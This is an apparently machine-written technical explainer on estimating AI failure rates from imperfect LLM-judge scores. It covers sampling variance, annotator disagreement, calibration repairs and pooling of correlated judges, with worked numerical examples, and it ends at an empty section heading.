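# Estimating failure rates of AI systems from uncertain per-example judgements

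## What a failure rate is and how a judge measures it

The failure rate of an AI system is the share of its outputs that have some unwanted property, such as a false statement or a harmful reply. Evaluators use it to compare models and to decide whether a system is fit for release. Measuring it exactly would require someone to examine every output carefully, which usually costs too much when there are thousands. Evaluators therefore rely on a judge, which assesses every output cheaply but makes mistakes. The judge is usually a second language model with written instructions, though it can also be a trained classifier or a person working quickly. Its mistakes carry over into the measured rate, so the statistical problem is to get a sound estimate of the true failure rate from many imperfect judgements.

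The problem predates language models. Medical statisticians encountered it with imperfect tests for disease, and machine-learning researchers have studied it since 2005 under the name "quantification". People who evaluate AI systems have been slow to use their results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for small evaluations, cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. It calls running statistical tests on raw judge scores the most dangerous practice.

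### The rate in the set and the rate in the population

Suppose an evaluator sends 10,000 different prompts to a model, keeps one output for each, and 600 of the outputs are failures. The failure rate, θ in formulas, is 6%. As a description of those 10,000 outputs, that figure is exact if every output was labelled correctly. It can also serve as an estimate, from a sample, of the failure rate in a larger population, meaning all the prompts that could have been on the list and all the answers the model could have given to them. The population includes many possible answers to each prompt because language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a failure on one run and a harmless answer on another.

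*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions of an evaluation as random draws from an unseen "super-population". For a yes-or-no rate s over n independent questions, it gives the standard error as √(s(1 − s)/n), which is 0.0024 when s = 0.06 and n = 10,000. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 5.5% to 6.5%. The population rate is therefore uncertain by about half a percentage point either way, even if every output is labelled correctly.

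This uncertainty depends on how the outputs are related as well as how many there are. Miller splits the variance into one part from the choice of questions and another from the randomness of the answers. Sampling more answers per question reduces only the second part. Suppose the 10,000 outputs came from 1,000 prompts with ten answers each. If every prompt had the same 6% chance of a failure, the standard error would still be 0.24 points. If 60 of the prompts failed every time and the rest never did, ten answers to a prompt would give no more information than one, and the standard error would be 0.75 points. Questions that share a source have a similar effect. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34, compared with 0.44 from the formula for independent questions.

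*Beyond the Singular* (2025) models a benchmark in the same layered way and warns that sampling only one answer per prompt leaves a large variance. This applies when the benchmark's list of prompts is fixed. An evaluator who can choose which prompts to use for 10,000 outputs learns more about the population by adding new prompts than by repeating old ones.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make a closely related distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *New Report*, its announcement of the work, NIST calls performance on the questions of a benchmark "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the broader universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Benchmark accuracy holds the questions fixed but lets the answers vary, so it is more general than the share in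 a fixed set of outputs but less general than the rate in the whole population. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider.

A population rate also needs a stated population. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) tested how well GPT-4 counts the items in a list, using two seemingly equivalent wordings of the request. A statistical test firmly rejected the hypothesis that the two sets of results came from the same distribution. A success rate measured with one wording therefore applies only to that wording, even if it was measured on thousands of different lists. How the prompts were selected matters just as much. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), which labels expressions of grievance in text, fixes its population of sentences before any scoring. It estimates prevalence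 (the share of sentences with the property) only from a uniform random sample or from a sample reweighted to match a stated population. If a sample combines sentences that a dictionary flagged with sentences it didn't flag, in an arbitrary proportion, the share with the property doesn't estimate any well-defined quantity. The same is true of the failure rate on a test set that mixes everyday requests with hand-picked attacks.

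### Scores, verdicts and the judge's errors

For each output the judge returns a score, a number between 0 and 1 that purports to be the probability of a failure. Some judges return only a verdict, a plain yes or no. An evaluator can also turn scores into verdicts by choosing a threshold and flagging every output that reaches it. Suppose the judge of the 10,000 outputs uses only three different scores, and the threshold is 0.5:

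| Score | Outputs | Failures | Non-failures | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 9,000 | 180 | 8,820 | not a failure |
| 0.30 | 800 | 240 | 560 | not a failure |
| 0.90 | 200 | 180 | 20 | failure |
| All | 10,000 | 600 | 9,400 | 200 flagged |

The evaluator sees the scores, the number of outputs at each score and the verdicts. The two middle columns stay hidden until somebody reviews the outputs.

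These scores are calibrated, meaning that among outputs with score s, a fraction s are failures. Of the 800 outputs scored 0.30, 240 are failures, which is 30%. If only 80 had been failures, the score would have overstated the risk threefold. A judge can be calibrated and still be unable to tell failures from harmless answers. For example, a judge that gave all 10,000 outputs a score of 0.06 would be perfectly calibrated on this set.

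Sensitivity and specificity also describe the verdicts. Both terms come from medical testing, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard definitions. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the judge flags. Here it flags 180 of 600, so the sensitivity is 0.30 and the judge misses 70% of the failures. Specificity is the share of non-failures that the judge leaves unflagged. Here that is 9,380 of 9,400, or 0.998, so the judge almost never raises a false alarm.

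Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and the judge in the table has a J of 0.298. A judge with a J of 0 flags failures and non-failures at the same rate, so its verdicts give no information about the true failure rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* makes the same point about medical measurements.

Sensitivity, specificity and J depend on both the judge and its threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the same scores would flag 1,000 outputs, 420 of them failures. Sensitivity would rise to 0.70, specificity would fall to 0.938, and J would more than double, to 0.638. *QuaPy* (Moreo, Esuli and Sebastiani, 2021) describes a software library of the same name, which includes a method that looks for the threshold with the highest J, the share of positives flagged minus the share of negatives flagged.

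Papers differ in which class they count as positive, so readers comparing them need to check. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates accuracy, so it defines sensitivity as the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. In its example, the judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. With failure as the positive class, that judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90.

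### What makes a label the truth

The table takes the 600 failures as given, but in practice somebody has to decide whether an output is a failure. The reference label is the decision that the evaluator treats as the truth for that output, normally after careful human review. The outputs with both a judgement and a reference label form the labelled sample, which many papers call the calibration set. Sensitivity and specificity compare a judge with the reference labels, however accurate those labels are. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* (Trevethan, 2017) makes the same point about screening tests, whose sensitivity and specificity are relative to a reference standard.

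*Trends in silicosis prevalence and the healthy worker effect among gold miners*, a study of lung disease in South African miners, illustrates how much can depend on the reference. Two readers examined the same 841 chest X-rays and agreed on 67% of them. With reader II as the gold standard, reader I had a sensitivity of 92% but a specificity of only 58%. These three figures imply that reader II found the disease in about a quarter of the images and reader I in more than half, so the estimated prevalence is about twice as high when reader I is the reference.

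Reviewers of AI outputs can agree much better than that. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, pairs of annotators labelled 90 model responses and agreed on 80 of them (88.9%). The language-model judge agreed with individual annotators in 86.7% of 180 comparisons, and the paper concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with each other. The human figure has a standard error of roughly three percentage points because it rests on 90 comparisons, so the data cannot show whether the judge is slightly worse. Agreement rates also don't show who was right about the ten responses on which the annotators disagreed.

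A second look removes disagreement caused by carelessness, but some disagreement remains however careful the annotators are. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, where annotators had also highlighted the words behind their decision. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58.2% had a word overlap above one half, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. Pairs who disagreed on the label overlapped no less than pairs who agreed (0.586 against 0.568 on average, not a significant difference). Inattentive readers should overlap less when they disagree, so this result suggests that the annotators read the same evidence but drew the line between hateful and offensive in different places.

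When careful reviewers disagree, "the failure rate" can have at least two correct values, depending on how it is defined. Suppose five reviewers judge 100 outputs. All five call 10 of the outputs failures, two of the five call another 20 failures, and nobody objects to the remaining 70. The failure rate is 10% by majority label. It is 18% if defined as the average share of reviewers who call an output a failure, because each of the 20 disputed outputs adds two fifths of a failure.

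*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls these two treatments hard and soft aggregation. It also allows an output to count as positive once a chosen fraction of raters would say so, and it calls the cutoff a policy determination. In the example, a cutoff of two in five would put the rate at 30%. The paper adds that forced choices can lower the rate. A reviewer who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable has to pick one, and in the paper's simulations this gave a lower rate than letting reviewers tick every option they found reasonable.

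The number of reviewers per output matters more for the majority rate than for the average share. In the same simulations, decisions based on a single rating per item differed from those of the full population of raters on 30% of items. That figure is probably high for most real evaluations, since the simulated raters were divided on many items, but the problem remains when raters disagree less. With one randomly chosen reviewer per output, the measured failure rate will on average equal the average share, 18% in the example, because the individual deviations cancel. Adding more outputs will not bring it to the majority rate of 10%.

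Another objection to majority labels is that annotators can disagree systematically, in line with their values, and a single label discards this information (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, *Dealing with Disagreements*, 2021). *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) found that the majority label for sentiment agreed very poorly with around a third of the annotators, more than 450 people. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) cites research in which changing the jury's composition changed 14% of toxicity classifications. These objections are strongest for properties like offensiveness. A majority label reached after discussion is easier to defend for false statements of fact, where reviewers can look up the answer.

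The evaluator's choice of definition also determines which scores count as calibrated. In the example, a score of 0.40 for the disputed outputs is exactly right if θ is an average share of reviewers, but far too high if θ is a share of majority labels, because none of those outputs has a majority against it. Lee and colleagues avoid the question by assuming that human disagreement is absent or that a protocol fixed in advance resolves it. The table of 10,000 outputs rests on the same assumption.

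### Bias, variance and coverage

An estimate of θ has errors separate from the judge's errors on single outputs. A method's bias is its average result over many imagined repetitions minus the true value. A method that averages 4% when the true rate is 6% has a bias of −2 percentage points. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around that average. If reviewers label 400 outputs drawn at random from the 10,000, the share of failures they find will scatter around 6% with a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, 0.00014.

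Coverage is how often a method's intervals contain the true value. If a method is meant to have 95% coverage but its intervals contain the true value in 880 of 1,000 repetitions, its coverage is 88%. More data reduces the variance but not the bias, so large numbers of cheap judgements can mislead. With 100,000 judgements, a method with a bias of 2 percentage points produces very narrow intervals, and practically all of them exclude the true value.

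### From disease screening to quantification

In disease screening, a health service gives many people a cheap test to estimate how many are ill. Because the test misses some ill people and flags some healthy ones, the share of positive results is not a reliable estimate, but epidemiologists learned to correct it using the test's known error rates. *Unified Framework for Quantification* (2016) traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck and credits George Forman with the name "quantification". Forman worked on the problem at HP, which needed to track the changing shares of different support issues in its logs. According to *A Review on Quantification Learning* (González, Castaño and colleagues, 2016), Forman gave the first formal definition of the task for machine learning in 2005. He defined a quantifier as something that takes a set of unlabelled items and estimates how the classes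 are distributed in it.

Political scientists, market researchers and ecologists also need to describe a group as a whole rather than find particular items in it, as Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani (2021) say of such fields in *LeQua@CLEF2022*. The obvious method, called "classify and count", is to classify every item and count the positives. A variant, "probabilistic classify and count", adds up the scores instead. Researchers have repeatedly found that classify and count gives poorer estimates than methods designed for the purpose. *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* (2018) explains that developers optimise most classifiers for accuracy on single items, which is a different goal from an accurate count.

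A judge can classify most outputs correctly and still miscount the failures. The judge in the table is wrong on 440 of the 10,000 outputs, an accuracy of 95.6%, but it flags 200 outputs when 600 are failures. A second judge that missed 300 failures and raised 300 false alarms would be wrong on 600 outputs but would flag the correct number, 600. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) gives a similar example, in which false positives and false negatives cancel and an imperfect classifier reports the correct total of 1,000. The paper still describes the method as systemically flawed, because the errors cancel only under specific conditions. If the second judge kept the same sensitivity and specificity on a set of 10,000 outputs with 1,200 failures, it would flag about 880. Such a change in the failure rate between sets is called a prevalence shift, and Esuli and colleagues expect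 classify and count to do worse as the shift grows.

A quantification method makes one estimate per set of examples, so testing it takes many sets. In *Tweet Sentiment Quantification*, Moreo and Sebastiani (2021) repeated an influential comparison that Sebastiani had co-written, which tested eight methods once on each of 11 collections of tweets. They liken that to testing a classifier on 11 documents. They ran 5,775 times as many experiments, artificially varying the prevalence of each sentiment, and got very different results. By the same reasoning, a judge whose failure count matched the human count on one model's outputs has passed only one test.

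## Getting a usable probability from a judge

The scores in the table of 10,000 outputs are calibrated by assumption. A real judge produces text, and the evaluator has to turn that text, or the computation behind it, into a number between 0 and 1. The evaluator can read off the probability the judge gives to its answer, ask it to state a confidence, run it several times and take the share of "yes" answers, or pool several judges. These methods can give very different numbers for the same output. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and a poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, so evaluators who test calibration should say which signal they tested.

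### The probability of the answer token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one it computes a number, the logit, for every token it could write next, and a higher logit means a more likely token. Suppose the judge must answer with a single letter, A for a failure and B for anything else. If the logits of the two letters are z_A and z_B, the score is

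s = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_A − z_B)).

A difference of −0.85 gives a score of 0.30, and a difference of −3.9 gives 0.02. Getting the score takes one short call to the model, but the interface has to return token probabilities, and some don't. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites several studies in which token probabilities were well calibrated for multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. In those studies, confidence means the chance that the model's own answer is correct. Judging someone else's output is a similar task, but a model that is well calibrated on exam questions may not be well calibrated on harmful replies.

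An evaluator who keeps only the judge's most likely token discards the probabilities of all the others. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much this matters. They tested four judges, GPT-4o and three much smaller models, on pairs of responses where people had preferred one. They used 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. In the simplest setting, the judge graded each response separately from 1 to 9. The researchers compared the most likely grade (the mode) with the probability-weighted average of all nine grades (the mean), counting how often each gave the preferred response the higher score, with a tie counting as half.

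The mean grade was more accurate than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, question format, data and prompt. When judges graded each response separately and without written reasoning, using the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the gain came from pairs whose most likely grades were tied, which made up 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama. The mean still had an accuracy of about 70% on those pairs.

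Reasoning before the verdict removed much of this extra information. When the prompt asked for a brief explanation first, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's grades on RewardBench, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.103 to 0.039, and Llama's fell from 0.101 to 0.060. The grade follows from the one line of argument the model has already written. Leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of the 40 comparisons that used mean grades. But when the judge had to name the better of two responses without grading them, the smaller models mostly needed the reasoning. Without it, one of them, Prometheus-2-7B, dropped from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. The judges date from 2023 and 2024. The experiment tested how well they order responses, so it doesn't establish that a mean grade is a calibrated probability.

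*Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the observation that newer models, after reasoning at length, assign nearly all the probability to one verdict. Weighting verdicts by their probabilities added little in the paper's experiments. Most of such a judge's uncertainty lies in which line of reasoning it happens to write, and an evaluator can see that only by running the judge more than once.

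### A confidence stated in words or numbers

Asking the judge for its confidence takes less compute than the alternatives. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tested prompts that request a confidence between 0 and 1, or between 0 and 100, alongside the verdict. This adds a few tokens to the reply and works through any interface. The number usually refers to the verdict, so the evaluator has to convert it to a probability of failure. For example, "not a failure, 90% sure" becomes 0.10. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) used phrases instead of numbers to judge whether shop search results were relevant. It mapped a scale from "About Even" to "Almost Certain" onto 0.5 to 1, and subtracted the result from 1 when the verdict was "irrelevant".

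A model's stated confidence is text that it has learned to write, and the number tends to be high and round. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that most stated values lie between 80% and 100% and are multiples of 5. Dadkhahi and colleagues found their model "almost always highly confident". Such coarse values distort the estimate most when failures are rare. In the table, 9,000 outputs each have a 2% risk, so the expected number of failures is 180. A judge that is "95% sure" each output is harmless gives each a score of 0.05, which implies 450 failures.

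Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence is worse than token probabilities. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidence is usually worse for models trained with reinforcement learning. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that reached opposite conclusions, and shows that which one appears better can depend on how the comparison is measured, even when the answers stay the same. An evaluator therefore has to test the signal on the task at hand.

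### The share of "yes" over repeated runs

An evaluator can also run the judge several times on the same output, with some randomness in its choice of words, and use the share of runs that return "failure" as the probability. This works through any interface and with judges that reason before giving a verdict. The compute required rises in proportion to the number of runs, and the scores are coarse. Five runs allow only six possible scores, so an output with a 2% risk of failure will score either 0 or at least 0.20.

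The share estimates how likely this judge is to return "failure" if it runs again. That is a measure of its consistency, which *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats as a separate question from bias. The chance that the output really is a failure also depends on how often the judge errs and how common failures are. Royer-Carenzi, Lorenzo and Pudlo (2025), in *Reconciling Binary Replicates*, derive the relationship for repeated medical tests. Suppose that each run flags a true failure with probability 0.80 and a non-failure with probability 0.10, that the runs err independently once the truth is fixed, and that a share θ of the outputs are failures. If h of k runs flag an output, Bayes' rule gives

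P(failure) = θ · 0.8^h · 0.2^(k−h) / [θ · 0.8^h · 0.2^(k−h) + (1 − θ) · 0.1^h · 0.9^(k−h)].

With five runs and a failure rate of 6%, the results are:

| Runs that flag the output | Share of "yes" | Chance of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00 | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4.3% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 62% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 98% |
| 5 | 1.00 | over 99.9% |

An output that two of the five runs flag has a share of 0.40 but is almost certainly harmless. If half of all outputs were failures, the same two flags would mean a 41% chance of failure. The errors don't cancel over the whole set. The average share is 0.06 × 0.80 + 0.94 × 0.10, or 14.2%, more than twice the true rate of 6%. Royer-Carenzi and colleagues prove that the bias of this average doesn't depend on the number of repeats, so a hundred runs per output would give the same 14.2%.

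The table also overstates how much repetition helps, because a language model's errors aren't independent across runs. If a judge mistakes a sarcastic reply for a threat, it will probably do so on every run, and five flags are then hardly better evidence than one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) lists MT-Bench results for 13 judges that compare two answers. The small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement between repeated runs, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it also changed its verdict on 18.9% of the pairs when the two answers swapped places, the highest rate of the 13. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) ran two small judges three times on each response, and the more consistent one agreed less well with human ratings.

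Larger experiments on question answering showed the same pattern. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers, with 50 samples for each question and setting. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent on the same questions but slightly more accurate.

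Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, put financial questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in several variants, such as with the options reordered or the question paraphrased. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8 out of 1, and more than three quarters of those were identical in every variant. Consistent answers were still wrong less often, with the paper's counts implying an error rate of about 6% among them and 34% among the rest. Both papers studied models answering questions, so their percentages don't transfer to judges, but a judge that is mistaken about an output can also repeat its mistake in the same way.

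The count of flags therefore still has to be converted into a probability. Dadkhahi and colleagues fit the conversion on a small labelled sample. Their judges compare two responses and may declare a tie, so each item yields a count of votes for the first response, votes for the second, and ties. The main input is half the logarithm of (votes for the first + 1) / (votes for the second + 1), which is 0.09 for a 5–4 result and 1.15 for a 9–0 result. A majority vote treats these two results alike. A second input measures how often the judge declared a tie. They scored errors by counting 1 for mistaking a win for a tie and 2 for mistaking it for a loss. On a set of factuality comparisons with 12 votes each from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fitted rule had a mean error of 0.451, against 0.647 for the majority vote. Increasing the number of votes from 4 to 12 improved the fitted rule and made the majority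 vote slightly worse.

### Testing scores with a reliability table

An evaluator can test scores from any source by grouping the labelled outputs by score and comparing each group's score with its share of failures. Suppose the judge in the running example gave each output one of five raw scores, and reviewers labelled 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs, chosen at random. To keep the arithmetic simple, the sample has exactly the same proportions of scores and failures as the full set, and contains 60 failures.

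| Raw score | Labelled outputs | Failures | Share that fail | Gap | Weight × gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 500 | 11 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| 0.10 | 400 | 7 | 0.018 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 16 | 0.320 | 0.180 | 0.009 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 8 | 0.267 | 0.433 | 0.013 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 18 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.001 |

This is a reliability table, and it shows that the judge's scores overstate the failure rate in every group. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the table as the average absolute gap between a group's average score and its share of failures, weighted by the group's share of the labelled outputs. The last column gives each group's contribution, and these add up to 0.070. When the scores take many different values, the evaluator first sorts them into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and uses the average score in each bin.

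Ding measured three signals from GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. The ECE was 0.30 for agreement between repeated runs, 0.32 for stated confidence, and 0.39 for a method that asks the model whether a proposed answer is true and reads the token probability. The sample is too small to rank them, and the program couldn't extract a stated confidence from 11 of the 50 replies.

Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) mention in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* that fixed bins distort the ECE and that errors can cancel inside a bin. If 100 outputs scored 0.10 fail 20% of the time and 100 outputs scored 0.20 fail 10% of the time, a bin that holds both groups has an average score of 0.15 and a failure share of 0.15. It contributes nothing to the ECE, although every score in it is wrong. Random variation, by contrast, raises the ECE. Because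 the ECE adds up absolute gaps, even a perfectly calibrated judge looks somewhat miscalibrated when groups are small. In the table, the share of failures among the 20 highest-scored outputs has a standard error of about 0.07, which is too large to tell a true share of 0.90 from one of 0.95.

When failures are rare, a useless judge can also have a low ECE. A judge that gave every output a score of 0 would have an ECE of 0.060 on this sample, lower than the 0.070 of the judge in the table. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the truth, where the truth is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and the judge in the table has a Brier score of 0.047, compared with 0.060 for the judge that always gives 0. Reporting both the ECE and the Brier score helps avoid choosing the wrong judge.

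### Repairing scores with Platt scaling and isotonic regression

If the raw scores rank riskier outputs higher, an evaluator can keep their order and change their values. Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for an earlier kind of classifier, does this with a smooth curve. When the raw scores are already probabilities, a convenient version first converts each score s to its log-odds, x = ln(s / (1 − s)). It then chooses two numbers, a and b, so that the new scores 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx)) make the observed labels as likely as possible. This is a logistic regression with one input, which standard software fits quickly.

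The log-odds of the scores in the table above run from −2.94 for 0.05, through 0 for 0.50, to 2.94 for 0.95. The best fit is a = −1.24 and b = 1.01. Since b is almost 1, the correction multiplies the odds of a failure by e^−1.24, or 0.29, at every score. A raw score of 0.50 means odds of 1 to 1, which become 0.29 to 1, a probability of 0.225.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower risk of failure. The method sorts the groups by raw score and computes the share of failures in each. Wherever a group has a lower share than the group before it, the method merges the two and gives them their combined share, repeating this until the shares never fall. In the table, the outputs scored 0.10 fail less often than those scored 0.05, so the two groups merge, with 18 failures among 900 outputs, or 0.02. The outputs scored 0.70 fail less often than those scored 0.50,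 so these groups merge too, with 24 failures among 80, or 0.30. The top group stays at 0.90.

| Raw score | Share that fail | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.320 | 0.225 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.267 | 0.406 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.900 | 0.851 | 0.90 |

The isotonic scores are the three scores of the running example.

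Platt scaling reduces the ECE on these 1,000 outputs from 0.070 to 0.019, and isotonic regression reduces it to zero if the outputs are grouped by their new scores. The zero is guaranteed because isotonic regression set each score equal to the share of failures in the same data. A fair test of either method needs labelled outputs that weren't used to fit it. Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it can work with few labels, but it misses any pattern that its curve can't fit. Isotonic regression can fit any rising pattern, including one that arose by chance. If all 20 outputs in the top group had happened to be failures, it would have given every future output with a score of 0.95 a failure probability of 1. With a few dozen failures in the labelled sample, Platt scaling is usually the safer choice.

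Neither method can fix a judge that ranks outputs badly, and scores that are calibrated over the whole set can still be miscalibrated for one kind of prompt. Divekar and Majumder applied isotonic regression to their judges' stated confidence, but estimates that used only the judges' scores remained clearly biased. They describe their two Claude judges as well calibrated because most relevant results scored at least 0.5 and most irrelevant ones at most 0.4. This shows that the judges could tell relevant results from irrelevant ones, which a judge can do without being calibrated.

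### When the interface hides the probabilities

The reliability table and the repair for token probabilities may still be usable when an interface returns only text. Some of these interfaces have a setting called logit_bias, which adds a chosen number to the logit of one token before the model picks its answer. Plaud and colleagues use it to test whether a hidden score lies above or below a threshold. For a threshold of 0.2, which corresponds to log-odds of −1.39, the evaluator adds 1.39 to the logit of the "failure" token. An output with a hidden score of 0.30 has log-odds of −0.85, so the addition raises its total above zero and the judge answers "failure". If the hidden score is 0.02, the total stays far below zero and the judge does not answer "failure".

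Repeating this with different thresholds would narrow down each score, as in a game of "higher or lower", but it takes several calls per output. Plaud and colleagues ask only one question about each labelled output, with a threshold drawn at random. One answer reveals little about that output's score, but averaging over many outputs can still estimate measures such as the Brier score, because these can be rewritten as averages over all thresholds. Take a harmless output with a hidden score of 0.30, which should contribute 0.30², or 0.09, to the Brier score. For a random threshold t between 0 and 1, record 2t if the judge flags the output and 0 if it doesn't. A threshold of 0.2 gives 0.4 and a threshold of 0.6 gives 0, and the average over all thresholds is exactly 0.09. For a true failure, record 2(1 − t) if the judge doesn't flag the output and 0 if it does.

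The same trick can correct scores that are hidden. The experiments used temperature scaling, which is Platt scaling with the parameter *a* fixed at 0, on four open models whose true probabilities were available for checking. The method used 1,024 labelled questions from either BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) or MMLU (exam questions). With one query per question, it recovered over 98% of the improvement that full access to the probabilities would have given. Reconstructing the scores first took five or six queries per question to do about as well.

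The evaluator can then run the judge at the fitted temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. The judge labels each output a "failure" with that output's repaired probability, so the share labelled "failure" among thousands of outputs estimates the average repaired probability.

Temperature scaling never changes a score of 0.50, so it couldn't have corrected the judge in the reliability table, whose outputs scored 0.50 fail 32% of the time. The construction also covers other smooth, increasing curves, including Platt scaling, but the experiments didn't test them. One answer per output carries less information than a probability, so estimating the calibration error to the same precision takes more labelled outputs. The judge also has to answer immediately with one of two fixed tokens, and many interfaces don't offer the required setting.

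### Pooling several judges without reference labels

With several judges, the share that flag an output can also serve as a score. It takes one call per judge and has the same flaw as the share over repeated runs, since two flags out of three don't mean a 67% chance of a failure. A model that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979 turns such votes into probabilities without reference labels. It gives each judge its own sensitivity and specificity, and assumes that the judges' errors are independent given whether the output is actually a failure.

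Expectation-maximisation fits the model in rounds. It begins with a rough guess for each output, such as the share of judges that flagged it. It computes the failure rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity as if these guesses were correct. It then uses those figures and Bayes' rule to compute a new probability of failure for every output, giving more weight to the better judges. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. If the estimated failure rate is 6% and three judges each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, an output flagged by two of them has a 48% chance of being a failure, and an output flagged by all three has a 97% chance.

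An evaluator can estimate how accurate the judges are without knowing any correct answers, by using the pattern of agreement among them. Three judges with yes-or-no verdicts can produce eight patterns, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the failure rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. Three judges are therefore just enough, provided that they do better than chance. This method relies on the independence assumption. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines what follows from each judge's flag rate alone, without that assumption. If a judge makes errors at the same rates on every model, its flag rates can show which models fail more often. But flag rates generally can't reveal the failure rate itself, however many judges the evaluator adds. A flag rate of 14.2% could come from the judge in the repeated-runs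 example with a failure rate of 6%, or from a perfect judge with a failure rate of 14.2%.

Errors that the judges share violate the assumption, and fitting the model doesn't reveal the most damaging kind. Suppose three judges flag all 600 failures among 10,000 outputs, but also flag the same 300 harmless replies, which quote a threat in order to condemn it. Then 900 outputs have three flags and 9,100 have none. Dawid and Skene's model fits these votes perfectly with three flawless judges and a failure rate of 9%, when the true rate is 6%. A fourth judge that made the same errors would make the wrong estimate look more certain.

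Different language models tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, k judges with correlation r are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. This gives 2.2 for the nine judges, and adding more with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the matching result for variance, which levels off as voters are added if their correlation stays above zero.

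On the 319 items where all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's model was 70.7% accurate, slightly below the 72.0% of a plain majority vote, but on a task with two possible answers it was slightly better, at 89.5% against 88.7%. Many of the items divide human readers too, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings. Ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, though, because the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 independent ones on RewardBench, where the correct answers are fixed.

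Mixing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.21 in a panel of ten judges, making the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. However, the dependence was stronger among the most accurate frontier models. Human review is a more dependable check. In the example with three judges, an evaluator who reviewed a random 60 of the 900 unanimous flags would find about 20 harmless replies.

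## Adding up probabilities or counting verdicts

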